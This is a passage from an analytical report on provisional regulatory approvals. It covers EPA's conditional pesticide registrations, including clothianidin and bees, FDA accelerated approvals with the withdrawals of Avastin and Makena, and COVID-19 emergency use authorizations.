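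EPA also conditionally registered a weedkiller called Imprelis, whose harm was easier to see. It granted the registration in August 2010 and asked the maker, DuPont, for two more studies, which officials later said concerned human health. By the following summer, several states were reporting damage to evergreens, especially Norway spruce and white pine. DuPont suspended sales on 4 August 2011, and EPA ordered a halt a week later. EPA had never required a study on trees, and officials told GAO that the standard data requirements did not capture this risk. Regulators acted within a year because the dying trees in treated lawns were easy to see. Harm from clothianidin is harder to identify because bee colonies die for many reasons, and nobody can tell by looking at a weak hive whether the pesticide was responsible.

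### Wider use before an answer

The uses of clothianidin expanded while its risk to bees remained unresolved. The 2003 assessment had covered seed coatings at up to 0.1 pounds per acre. By 2010, according to DeCant and Barrett, EPA had also reviewed uses on turf, tobacco, apples, pears and ornamental plants. For these uses, growers could apply it directly to soil or leaves at up to 0.4 pounds per acre. By then, most American maize grew from seed coated with clothianidin or with thiamethoxam, a related insecticide that breaks down into clothianidin.

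In 2003 EPA's scientists also warned that clothianidin had the properties of a chemical that could contaminate groundwater widely, and that nobody had monitored groundwater for it. They said monitoring might be needed if Bayer asked for approval to apply it directly to land. In 2010 direct application was among the uses under review or already on labels, and EPA's scientists were still planning to request the monitoring study.

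EPA therefore loosened its limits on clothianidin's use before Bayer had delivered a satisfactory bee study. It could have refused new uses until it had the study. Under FIFRA, once EPA has announced that a pesticide exceeds the agency's limits for dietary risk, it can't conditionally approve the pesticide for another major food crop while it reviews the problem. The U.S. Code has no equivalent rule for risks to bees.

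### The European field experiment of 2017

A much larger experiment, published in 2017, compared oilseed rape, the crop from which canola was bred, grown from seed with and without a neonicotinoid coating containing either clothianidin or thiamethoxam. Researchers led by Britain's Centre for Ecology and Hydrology ran it at dozens of sites in Germany, Hungary and the United Kingdom. Bayer and Syngenta, which made the coatings, paid for much of the work.

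In the experiment, honeybee colonies near treated crops did worse on some measures in Hungary and the United Kingdom, but better on some in Germany. In Hungary, colonies near clothianidin-treated crops were also smaller the following spring. Wild bees reproduced less where their nests contained more neonicotinoid residue.

The researchers suggested that the German colonies had been healthier and had eaten a more varied diet. The companies emphasised the inconsistency, a reasonable objection because a study that measures many things in three countries will find some differences by chance. The wild bee result is harder to attribute to chance because it linked reproduction to measured residues. EPA's question was probably too broad for the study it required. If the effect on honeybees does depend on disease and on what else is in flower, no single experiment in one Canadian province could have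 answered that question for the whole United States.

### Clothianidin's status in 2026

Clothianidin was still legal in 2026, and companies held registrations for treating maize, soybean and canola seed, among other crops. SDSU Extension, the agricultural advice service of South Dakota State University, lists twelve neonicotinoid products that EPA cancelled in May 2019, several of which contained clothianidin. The makers had requested the cancellations as part of a lawsuit settlement with beekeepers and environmental groups.

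The remaining products came under registration review, which EPA must conduct for every pesticide every fifteen years. EPA invited comments on draft decisions for clothianidin and four related chemicals in *Pesticide Registration Review; Proposed Interim Decisions for Several Neonicotinoid Pesticides* (2020). The first round of these reviews was originally due by October 2022. Messina (2024), in slides from a meeting of pesticide regulators, reported that Congress had moved the deadline to 1 October 2026 and that 789 reviews were due by then.

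EPA has recorded the conditions of 2003 as met. The 2022 edition of its table marks all seven of clothianidin's requirements as "satisfied". For the bee study, the table cites, without explanation, the same two documents that DeCant and Barrett had downgraded in 2010. EPA may have changed its mind again, or it may not have updated the entry.

### The audit of 2013

EPA's poor record-keeping extended well beyond this case. In 2010 NRDC asked the agency how many conditional registrations it had granted. The data showed that more than 3,200 pesticides had been conditional since 1995 and 2,100 since 1990. A member of Congress then asked GAO to investigate.

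The auditors worked from September 2011 to August 2013. They read the law and EPA's guidance and internal reviews, interviewed EPA officials, and sent a questionnaire to 35 organisations, 24 of which gave usable answers. When asked, EPA could not tell them how many conditional registrations had overdue data, or how many had data that nobody at the agency had reviewed.

EPA's database held 16,156 active registrations and classed 11,205 (69%) as conditional. EPA said the count was far too high. The software did not let staff change a product's status once its maker had met every condition. Staff had also classed registrations as conditional when they only wanted a label change. They could find the true number only by going through the paper files, which they began doing in May 2012 for all of the roughly 16,000 products.

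Twenty product managers were each responsible for about 800 registrations. They tracked missing studies with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory. GAO had reported the same problem in 1986. EPA replied then that it was developing an automated system, but it still had none in 2013.

EPA took years to notice that some required studies were missing or unreviewed. It registered a weedkiller containing foramsulfuron in November 2002 and required two plant studies by December 2004. In 2012 it discovered that it had never received them. The maker said it did not intend to supply them, and EPA cancelled the product in February 2013. The maker of acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid like clothianidin, submitted a honeybee study in 2001, before EPA registered the product. About ten years later, EPA found that nobody had reviewed the study.

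EPA defended its record by citing a staff review of 544 conditional registrations from 2004 to 2010, which concluded that companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time. GAO could not confirm the figure, partly because EPA could not find some of the documents. EPA officials argued that routine work, such as reviewing a request to change a label, would usually reveal missing data. GAO answered that this could take years, and that a company already selling its product had less reason to hurry. Drug regulators would face the same problem with late confirmatory trials.

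Officials also said they could not recall any case in which the additional data had led them to cancel a registration. EPA may have screened products well at the start, or the studies may have had little influence once a product was on sale. Four of the five industry groups that answered the questionnaire took roughly the first view, and said the public faced little risk from missing data because EPA had already judged the products safe enough to register. Nobody could tell which explanation was right, because EPA did not know which studies it had.

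The outside groups disagreed about the value of conditional registration. Fourteen of 17 respondents from consumer, industry, legal, farming and state bodies saw significant benefits, mainly faster access to new products for growers who had few alternatives. Thirteen of 18 respondents from consumer, environmental, legal, scientific and state bodies saw serious drawbacks, and six of those 13 wanted EPA to stop registering new active ingredients conditionally. GAO did not choose the respondents at random, so these numbers do not measure opinion in general.

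EPA agreed with all of GAO's recommendations. It introduced new database codes, trained its staff to use them and planned a better tracking system. Since late 2010, managers had also met every quarter to check whether each proposed conditional registration of a new ingredient was justified, and officials said the number of such registrations had generally fallen as a result. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell quotes EPA as saying it would explore using conditional registration less.

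In 2014 the EPA published its table of conditional registrations since 2000. The agency concluded that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data, according to a trade report, AgroPages' *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page* (2014). The web page for a later edition of the table, EPA's *Status of Conditional Registrations under FIFRA sec.3(c)(7)(C) from 2000 through 2023*, describes the uncompleted requirements as few.

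The table shows many completed studies, but some were very late. Field trials of the insecticide buprofezin on cantaloupe were due at the end of 2003 and arrived in June 2011. Data on the weedkiller ethametsulfuron-methyl were due in April 2005. The table lists none as received, and EPA cancelled the products in February 2013, almost eight years after the deadline. A count of completed requirements also gives the same weight to a test of how well a chemical keeps in storage as to the study of clothianidin and bees.

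### Flubendiamide and the promise to withdraw

EPA tried to settle in advance how its permission for another insecticide, flubendiamide, would end. It registered the chemical conditionally in 2008 for Bayer and a partner company. EPA was concerned that flubendiamide and a long-lived breakdown product might build up in ponds and streams and kill small animals that live in the sediment. The companies agreed that if EPA reviewed the new data and found unreasonable adverse effects, they would promptly ask EPA to cancel the registration.

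Early in 2016 EPA made that finding and told the companies to keep their promise. Bayer refused, saying that EPA's computer models overestimated the build-up and that measurements in real streams and ponds showed no such danger. It also argued that EPA should never have made the company give up a full hearing on the science in exchange for a registration.

EPA then used its power to cancel a conditional registration whose holder has broken a condition. The hearing in such a case covers only whether the company met the condition and what should happen to existing stocks, so Bayer could not use it to reopen the scientific argument. By the end of that summer, an EPA judge and then the agency's appeals board had upheld the cancellation, though farmers could still use up what they had bought.

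Bayer did not withdraw voluntarily as promised, but the promise made the dispute much shorter. EPA only had to show that Bayer had broken an agreement. Without one, it would have had to defend its whole risk assessment before it could cancel the registration. However, a regulator with bad science could also win this way, so such a promise is fair only if the company has had a proper chance to contest the evidence beforehand.

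### Nanosilver and the public-interest test

Two products containing nanosilver, tiny silver particles that kill microbes, raised the question of what counts as the public interest. EPA conditionally registered the first, made by the Swiss company HeiQ for textiles, in December 2011. HeiQ had four years to supply the missing studies or face cancellation.

In September 2022, almost eleven years after registration, 21 of the 40 requirements in EPA's table for HeiQ were still open. Nine were satisfied, and EPA had dropped the other ten. For many of the open requirements, HeiQ had asked for a waiver instead of sending a study, and EPA had refused. Other tests depended on earlier results. The fish study, for example, was on hold until EPA had results for water fleas and aquatic plants, and EPA had rejected the water flea study. Testing in stages saves money and uses fewer animals, but here one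 inadequate study delayed several others while the registration continued.

EPA registered the second product, an additive from the company NanoSilva, in May 2015. It reasoned that registration was in the public interest because the additive needed less silver than conventional silver products and released less of it, so it could reduce the amount of silver reaching the environment. NRDC and other groups challenged the decision, and a federal appeals court annulled the registration on 30 May 2017.

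The judges accepted that each treated item might release less silver, but total releases would fall only if manufacturers replaced conventional silver with nanosilver and did not also add nanosilver to many new products. EPA had assumed both without evidence. The law requires a separate finding that early use serves the public, and EPA had not supported it, so the court did not have to decide whether nanosilver was dangerous.

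The ruling ended NanoSilva's registration after two years, whereas HeiQ kept its registration for years with its studies overdue. The ruling also ended NanoSilva's duty to produce evidence. EPA's table marks as "vacated" all thirty studies the company would have had to supply, on subjects from inhalation to effects on aquatic life.

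## Accelerated drug approval and its first contested withdrawals, 1987 to 2023

The FDA created accelerated approval, a pathway for provisional approval, in 1992, largely because of AIDS. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency could not recall cancelling a pesticide because of data that arrived after registration, but by 2023 the FDA had twice ended an accelerated approval against the maker's wishes because a confirmatory study had failed. It revoked the breast cancer approval of Avastin in 2011 and the approval of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2023.

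### From AIDS drugs to the 1992 rule

In the 1980s AIDS usually killed people within a few years of diagnosis, while US law required proof that a drug worked before a company could sell it. The FDA loosened its rules in steps. In 1987 it let patients with AIDS and other grave illnesses take experimental drugs outside trials. Charles Moertel, a cancer researcher at the Mayo Clinic, told Marwick of The Scientist that this was "a totally irresponsible regulatory act". The same year the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, without the second trial it normally expected to confirm the first. Under an interim rule of October 1988 for life-threatening illnesses, the agency still expected a second trial in most cases, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet (1988).

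Activists thought this was far too slow. That same month, the group ACT UP held a large demonstration at the FDA's headquarters under the slogan "drugs into bodies". Its members argued that caution also led to deaths, because people with AIDS would die before conventional trials finished. The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO (2022), credits patients and advocacy groups with making the agency reconsider how it handled fatal diseases that had no treatment.

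Regulators came to accept much of this argument. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992) stated the aim of making drugs that improved on existing treatments widely available "at the earliest time consistent with the law". The FDA wrote this rule itself, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had written its own for reactors. One commenter suggested asking Congress to change the law first, but the agency replied that it already had the authority. Congress put the pathway into statute in 1997.

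### How the rule works

The rule took effect on 11 January 1993. It covers drugs that treat serious or life-threatening illnesses and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must show in well-controlled trials that its drug changes a surrogate measure "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory study to the standard of an ordinary approval. The FDA expected that this study would usually be under way when it approved the drug.

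If the study shows a benefit, the special conditions end and the approval becomes an ordinary one. If the study fails, or the company doesn't pursue it with due diligence, the FDA may withdraw the drug through a shortened procedure. The company has 15 days to ask for a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence, according to Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*. A panel of outside advisers votes at the hearing, and then the commissioner decides. The rule sets no deadline for that decision, and the drug stays on sale in the meantime.

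One commenter thought "conditional approval" would be a clearer name than "accelerated approval". The FDA answered that the purpose was speed and that these drugs would meet the same legal standard as any others. This helped patients, because insurers could not easily dismiss an approved drug as experimental. But it also gave a drug still waiting for its main trial the same official status as one that had passed.

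Paul Leber, the FDA's head of neuropharmacology, objected that the rule relied on "the speculations of experts" about unvalidated surrogates, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA ACCELERATED APPROVAL REG IS INCONSISTENT WITH FD&C ACT*. The FDA conceded that "reasonably likely" was a matter of judgment. It set no general criteria, arguing that the reasons a surrogate was persuasive for one disease might not apply to another.

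### Didanosine and the CD4 count

In 1991 the FDA approved the AIDS drug didanosine because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, white blood cells that coordinate the immune response. The count worked well as a surrogate because HIV destroys these cells, and patients become ill as their count falls.

The agency had good reason to trust CD4 counts, because studies of AZT had already shown how changes in them related to patients' later health, and didanosine targets the same viral enzyme as AZT. Trials measuring illness and death, supervised by a government institute, were also nearly complete. The maker had agreed in advance to withdraw the drug quickly if the trials showed no benefit, much as Bayer later did for the insecticide flubendiamide. No withdrawal was needed, because in one of these trials patients who switched from AZT to didanosine did better than those who stayed on AZT.

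The disappearance of a tumour can be a similar guide. The FDA noted in 1992 that, in many cancers, patients whose tumours disappeared completely and did not return also lived longer. It would therefore generally accept such responses as a surrogate for survival in patients for whom other treatments had failed.

### How a surrogate can mislead

A drug can change a surrogate without changing the outcome, because the two may be correlated without one causing the other. Some osteoporosis drugs, for example, made bones denser but did not reduce fractures.

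A drug can also improve the surrogate while doing harm by another route. After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats, which doctors regarded as a warning of sudden death. It seemed obvious that suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more of the patients who took them died. The FDA cited this trial in the 1992 rule as a reason for caution.

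Even a good surrogate is no help if the first trial exaggerates the drug's effect on it. This is one reason the FDA normally asks for two trials, though it sometimes accepts one if the design is excellent and the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Avastin and Makena each won provisional approval mainly on a single trial, and later trials of each drug did not reproduce the size of the original effect.

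### Avastin, 2008 to 2011

Avastin, made by Roche's subsidiary Genentech, cuts off the blood supply that tumours need to grow. The FDA had already approved it for colon and lung cancer when Genentech applied to sell it for breast cancer that had spread. The main evidence came from the E2100 trial, which gave women the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel either alone or with Avastin. The trial's surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

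Avastin lengthened the median time to progression by 5.5 months but did not significantly lengthen life. In December 2007 the FDA's advisers voted five to four against approval, according to a memo by the head of the agency's cancer drug office, *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010). The FDA approved this use anyway on 22 February 2008 because Avastin delayed progression by so much. Genentech had to submit results from two trials already in progress, AVADO and RIBBON1, which combined Avastin with other chemotherapy drugs.

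Avastin again delayed progression in these trials, but by much less. The delay was 0.9 months in AVADO, and 1.2 or 2.9 months in RIBBON1, depending on the chemotherapy. Neither trial showed that women lived longer on Avastin. The drug also caused strokes, heart attacks and bleeding, and doctors attributed the deaths of about 1% of the women in the breast cancer trials to it.

Pazdur suspected that E2100 had overestimated the effect by chance. The researchers had stopped it early, after 357 of the 546 cases of progression or death they had planned to wait for, while AVADO and RIBBON1 ran nearly to completion. A trial that stops as soon as its results look good is more likely to stop when chance has inflated them, so its estimate tends to be too high.

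### The arguments for keeping Avastin

Genentech asked to keep the approval while it ran another trial. The Hospitalist's *Genentech Appeals to FDAs Regulatory Flexibility on Avastin* reports that the company planned to make this trial central to its case. The trial would again combine Avastin with paclitaxel, and would look for a biological marker to identify the women who benefited most. Genentech argued that paclitaxel might work unusually well with Avastin. This was possible, but Pazdur found no laboratory or clinical evidence for it, and Genentech had itself proposed using trials with other chemotherapy drugs to confirm Avastin's benefit.

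John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said that waiting for another trial "could undermine the integrity of the accelerated approval program", according to FDAnews' *Drug Industry Daily* (2011). If a company could respond to each failed study by promising another, a provisional approval might never end.

At the public hearing in June 2011, about three dozen doctors, patients and relatives spoke, most of them in favour of Avastin. Priscilla Howard had taken it for over two years and her cancer had not progressed. "I want every available weapon in my arsenal as I fight this devastating disease," she said (Salahi, 2011, *Avastin Pits Breast Cancer Patients Against FDA Experts*). According to a HealthWorks Collective report from the hearing, most of the women who testified thought they had responded unusually well. Women who had died on the drug could not testify. The survivors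 had also received chemotherapy, so nobody could tell how much Avastin had contributed in any one case.

Patient groups were divided. Diana Zuckerman, who led a cancer charity and had lost close friends to breast cancer, supported withdrawal in her testimony (Zuckerman, 2011).

Representative Sue Myrick made a better argument for Avastin at a congressional hearing that summer. She said that women with a fatal cancer might reasonably accept the danger, and asked why the drug could not be approved with suitable warnings. The risk did fall on the patients themselves, unlike the risk from a reactor. But Myrick also assumed that Avastin lengthened some women's lives, which no trial had shown. Doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer without the FDA's endorsement because it remained on the market for other cancers, although insurers might not pay.

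Genentech's strongest scientific point was that three trials had found a delay in progression too consistent to be chance. The FDA had never said how long a delay would be enough. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg declined to set a cutoff even in her final decision, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Decision Leaves Lingering Uncertainty*. A month or two without tumour growth might be worth having if it spared women pain, but the trials had not recorded symptoms caused by progression. Genentech was responsible for that gap because it had to prove the benefit.

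The advisers voted unanimously for withdrawal, and Hamburg revoked the approval on 18 November 2011. This was the first time the FDA had completed the hearing procedure (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). In 2010 the agency had proposed withdrawing the blood pressure drug midodrine, but it put off the hearing and invited discussion of further trials. In Vivo Blog (2011) argued that other drug companies should welcome the Avastin decision, because a working withdrawal process would preserve early approval.

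### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena is a synthetic form of progesterone, a hormone that helps sustain pregnancy. On 3 February 2011 the FDA approved it for women who were carrying one baby and had previously given birth too early without a medical cause. In the trial behind the approval, fewer women on Makena than on placebo gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial was too small to show whether their babies were healthier, so the FDA used the timing of birth as a surrogate for the baby's health. This was sensible because babies born very early are much more likely to die or fall seriously ill.

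The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, randomly assigned 1,708 women to Makena or placebo, nearly four times as many as the first trial. It measured births before 35 weeks and a combined score for illness and death among newborns. In 2019 it failed on both measures. Makena had no detectable effect on early birth, the surrogate, so the trial did not show that the surrogate was a poor predictor of newborns' health.

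The maker, Covis, accepted that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit but argued that the trial had enrolled the wrong women. The first trial took place in the United States, while PROLONG recruited mostly abroad, including in Russia and Ukraine, and its participants had a lower risk of early birth. The approval itself may have helped push recruitment abroad, since American women had little reason to risk getting a placebo when a doctor could prescribe the drug. A patient representative at the 2022 hearing told the panel that she "would find a way to get it" in that situation.

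Covis proposed keeping Makena on sale for women at higher risk while it ran a new trial. Covis had found signs of benefit in a subgroup of 87 women, about 5% of those in PROLONG. It used a new measure, the time from joining the trial to giving birth, counted up to 35 weeks of pregnancy. FDA reviewers objected that this measure treated stillbirths and miscarriages the same as live births. Covis also claimed that Makena worked better in women whose last baby had come especially early. The reviewers ran the same analysis on the first trial and did not find that pattern.

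Searching a failed trial for subgroups that benefited often turns up an apparent benefit by chance. If a drug does nothing and researchers check twenty independent subgroups, each with a one in twenty chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A subgroup found this way is a good reason to run another trial. Witten, who presided over the hearing, notes that Covis itself called its analysis "hypothesis generating".

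Preterm birth is more common among Black women in the United States, and several speakers objected to withdrawing their only approved treatment because of a trial conducted mainly among white women in Europe. The objection would have been strong if Makena had worked better for Black women in the American trial, but FDA reviewers looked for such a difference in both trials and found none. Susan Ellenberg, a statistician on the panel, rejected the claim that PROLONG was too small to show a benefit, because its results did not lean towards one, and Witten agreed.

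None of this proved that Makena was useless. Ellenberg said the evidence was back where it had been before anyone studied the drug, and that "We just don't know." One member abstained for much the same reason. The disagreement was partly about who should bear the burden of proof after a confirmatory study fails, and most of the panel thought the company still should.

They also had to consider Makena's harms, which could include blood clots and allergic reactions. One study had reported more cancer among people exposed to its active ingredient in the womb, who had no say in the exposure, although the FDA called that evidence indeterminate.

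The panel voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during another trial. The FDA withdrew approval of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023 (FDA notice, 2023). Commissioner Robert Califf said that "the touchstone of FDA drug approval is a favorable benefit-risk assessment" (Healio, *FDA requires withdrawal of preterm birth prevention drug approval*, 2023).

### How long the withdrawals took

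Nobody knows exactly when use of either drug stopped, so the withdrawal lags below end when approval ended. For Avastin, the lag starts when Genentech submitted the trial results, a date given in FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of Breast Cancer Indication for AVASTIN (Bevacizumab)* (2012). For Makena, it starts at the end of 2019, the latest possible date for the failure of PROLONG, so the true lag was longer.

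| | Avastin for breast cancer | Makena |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional approval | 22 February 2008 | 3 February 2011 |
| Confirmatory results | 16 November 2009 | 2019 |
| FDA proposes withdrawal | 16 December 2010 | 5 October 2020 |
| Hearing | 28–29 June 2011 | 17–19 October 2022 |
| Approval ends | 18 November 2011 | 6 April 2023 |
| Withdrawal lag | 24 months | at least 39 months |
| Total time approved | 45 months | 146 months |

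The wait for trial results kept Makena on the market longer than the withdrawal process did. Makena's trial, PROLONG, reported about eight years after the approval, while Avastin's trials took 21 months. The median for cancer drugs that completed their studies was 3.4 years (Mezher, 2018, *Accelerated Approval in Oncology*).

Much of the delay after the FDA proposed to withdraw Makena came from the procedure. Within nine days of the proposal the company had asked for a hearing, and within two months it had submitted its evidence. The FDA then took eight months to grant the hearing and another fourteen to hold it, partly because the two sides were arguing over documents and the questions for the panel. Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, but the new rules did not apply to cases already under way.

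Companies also had a financial reason to contest a withdrawal even if they expected to lose. Philippidis put Avastin's breast cancer sales at about $1 billion a year. At that rate, sales in the eleven months between the FDA's proposal and its final decision would have totaled around $900 million, though they may have fallen during the dispute.

Doctors sometimes cut back on a drug before the regulator withdrew its approval. Covis said that use of Makena fell by 45% after PROLONG was published. But some use probably continued after approval ended, since doctors could still prescribe Avastin and some Makena remained in stock.

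These dates also show how confident the FDA needed to be when it approved each drug. Assume, as in the earlier comparison of permission and refusal, that a good drug does as much good each month as a bad one does harm. Early approval makes sense only if the chance that the drug is good exceeds *X* / (*W* + *X*), where *X* is the time a bad drug stays approved and *W* is the time patients would otherwise wait for the evidence. For Avastin, *X* was 45 months and *W* was 21, so the chance had to be above 68%. For Makena, *W* is harder to estimate, because a company that could not sell its drug would probably have finished the trial sooner. If the trial had taken four years, the required chance would have been about 75%.

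## Emergency use authorization of medical products, 2004 to 2025

An emergency use authorization allows a medical product to be used in an emergency before the FDA has approved it for that use. The agency issued hundreds during the COVID-19 pandemic, for tests, treatments and vaccines. It can end an authorization much faster than it withdrew its approvals of Makena and of Avastin for breast cancer, which took years.

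### Section 564

Emergency use authorization comes from section 564 of the US drug law. Congress added the section in 2003 for military emergencies and extended it in 2004 to domestic and public health emergencies, according to the notes to *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use, because of a disease, for example, or a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. The FDA can then authorize a product if it concludes that:

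- the disease or threat can cause a serious or life-threatening condition;
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective";
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) quote FDA guidance from 2017 confirming that the "may be effective" standard for emergency authorization requires less evidence than ordinary approval. The FDA considers results from controlled trials if they are available, but the law does not require such trials. A product that has only an emergency authorization does not count as an approved alternative to another, so several unapproved vaccines could be in use at once.

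As far as the emergency allows, the FDA must set conditions to ensure that doctors and patients learn what is known and unknown about the product, that patients know they can refuse it, and that someone monitors and reports adverse events. The FDA may also require data on whether the product works, but it doesn't have to. Accelerated drug approval, by contrast, comes with a duty to run a confirmatory study.

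The FDA may revise or revoke an authorization when the emergency is over, when the product no longer meets the criteria, or when doing so is otherwise needed to protect public health. The law gives the maker no right to a hearing. It also leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, which makes them hard to challenge in court.

Emergency declarations used to expire after a year unless the Secretary renewed them. Congress removed that limit in 2013. Since then, if an authorization lasts more than a year, the government has had to explain in writing to the product's maker what is preventing full approval.

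### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the FDA relied on thin evidence to authorize two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for people in hospital with COVID-19. According to the memo that FDA (2020) later published, the drugs stopped the virus in laboratory cells. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group. In France, 20 patients who took hydroxychloroquine, some of them with an antibiotic, had less virus after six days than a comparison group not chosen at random. The FDA treated the amount of virus as a surrogate measure for recovery.

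The authorization sensibly covered only patients who could not join a clinical trial because none was available or taking part was not feasible. The drugs came from a government stockpile, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*. Doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine bought elsewhere because the FDA had long ago approved it for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis.

By June the evidence no longer supported the drugs. A randomised trial of 150 patients found that hydroxychloroquine did not clear the virus any faster. In RECOVERY, a much larger British trial, 25.7% of the 1,542 patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received usual care. The uncertainty range for the drug's effect ran from a 2% lower death rate to a 26% higher one, so a substantial benefit was very unlikely.

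FDA reviewers also found a flaw in the original laboratory argument. Earlier papers had compared the dose that worked in cells with the total amount of drug that builds up in the lungs. The reviewers thought the comparison should include only the drug that is free to act, and the authorized doses supplied far too little of it. A dose large enough to work would have been too toxic. The reviewers could have made this argument in March without waiting for any trial.

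RECOVERY's leaders announced their result on 5 June, and the FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, 79 days after granting it.

The authorization itself had produced almost no useful evidence. Hospitals were supposed to report what happened to each patient. By late May the government had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine from the stockpile and had outcomes for 1,763 patients, though many of the courses may never have reached a patient. Of the patients in those reports, 31.7% had died. Even complete reports would have lacked a comparison group to show how many would have died without the drug.

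Side-effect reports had a similar weakness. The FDA found 109 reports of serious heart problems in people who took either drug for COVID-19, 25 of whom died. But most of the people in these reports had also taken another drug that can disturb heart rhythm, and the agency didn't know how many people had taken the drugs overall.

### Antibody tests sold before review

On 16 March 2020 the FDA announced that companies could sell COVID-19 antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection, without an authorization. A company had to check the accuracy of its own test, notify the agency and state on its reports that the FDA had not reviewed the test. Only laboratories certified for complex testing were supposed to use the tests. By the definitions used here, this was closer to unregulated release than to provisional approval, because the FDA could not block a test before it went on sale.

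Shah and Shuren defended the policy on the FDA's behalf in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, arguing that researchers urgently needed to know how far the virus had spread and that leniency was safer for antibody tests than for tests that diagnose a current infection. The FDA was also under pressure to avoid delay after the government's first diagnostic test failed. In *Rough Seas for COVID-19 Serology Tests Lead to Course Correction by FDA* (2020), Mintz writes that the March policy was widely seen as an overcorrection.

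More than 175 antibody tests entered the market, according to *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021). Some sellers had previously marketed scar lotions or "male enhancement powder". The FDA listed the tests on its website, which made them look more official than they were. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it mistakenly believed could diagnose active infections. Their manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, but the true figure was close to 20%.

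*Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 serology assays reveals a range of test performance* (Whitman, Hiatt and colleagues, 2020) compared twelve tests that were available to the researchers in early April. They ran the tests on 108 blood samples collected before the pandemic, so every positive result from these was false. Specificity, the share of uninfected people who correctly test negative, ranged from 84.3% to 100%. They also tested 128 samples from 79 patients with confirmed infections. Only four tests had specificity above 95% and also detected more than 80% of infections in samples taken at least 16 days after symptoms began.

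A specificity of 84.3% is very poor when few people have had the disease. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have been infected and the test detects 90% of them. It correctly identifies 45 people and wrongly flags about 149 others, so more than three-quarters of the positive results are false. UCSF's *Testing the Tests* (2020) warned of this at a time when some officials were proposing "immunity passports" for people who tested positive, and people with false positives might have stopped taking precautions.

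On 4 May the FDA reversed the policy. Manufacturers now had to apply for authorization and submit their data within ten business days. The agency set minimum standards of 90% sensitivity (the share of infected people the test detects) and 95% specificity. The National Cancer Institute began testing some products independently.

Those standards were still fairly low. In the same town, a test that barely met them would have produced about 48 false positives and 45 true positives. West and colleagues report that a company could apply with as few as 75 samples from uninfected people. Even if none of those samples tested positive, the test's actual false-positive rate could have been as high as 4%, by the rule of three.

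The FDA eventually removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and issued import alerts for 88 companies, according to MedTech Dive. But West and colleagues found no recalls of tests that companies had already sold.

In 2021 Shuren and his colleague Timothy Stenzel called the original policy "flawed". They said that officials had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy, and that insurers had paid for unsupported uses. Oakes (2021), in *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*, quotes their conclusion that, in hindsight, they would not have allowed sales without review. This is unusually direct evidence about provisional approval, because the people who ran the policy concluded that labels and limits on users could not replace a standard for entering the market.

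### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine

For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for much more evidence than the law required. A vaccine goes to healthy people, most of whom would not become seriously ill in the following months, so a small risk matters more than it does for a dying patient. In October 2020 the agency told manufacturers that it expected data from a large trial, with at least half the participants followed for two months or more after their last dose. It also wanted the vaccine to prevent at least half of COVID-19 cases.

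The vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech easily passed. Their trial enrolled 43,548 people and randomly assigned half to the vaccine and half to a placebo. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports 8 cases among 17,411 people in the vaccine group and 162 among 17,511 in the placebo group. The risk was about 0.05% with the vaccine and 0.93% without it, a reduction of 95%. The median safety follow-up was two months, according to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*.

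The FDA authorized the vaccine on 11 December 2020. The evidence that it worked was already as strong as that for many fully approved products. The main open questions were how long protection would last and whether the vaccine caused rare or delayed harms. The FDA had earlier authorized hydroxychloroquine under the same section of the law without proof that it worked.

The FDA fully approved the vaccine for people aged 16 and over on 23 August 2021. By then about 12,000 vaccinated participants had been followed for at least six months. The FDA still required further studies of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that doctors had begun to report, mainly in young men after the second dose.

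### Losing the control group

Authorizing a medical product early can cut short the placebo comparison needed to judge it later. Once a vaccine is available outside its trial, participants want to know whether they received the vaccine or the placebo, and those who received the placebo ask for the vaccine. Refusing them is hard to justify, especially if they are nurses or elderly people during a deadly wave of infections.

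The most worried or most exposed participants are the first to leave the placebo group for the vaccine, so those who remain no longer resemble the vaccinated group. Once nearly everyone has been vaccinated, no comparison group remains. If a health problem appears two years later, researchers have to look for it in medical records, where vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in many other ways. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* concluded that vaccinating the placebo groups had made a long-term blinded study impossible.

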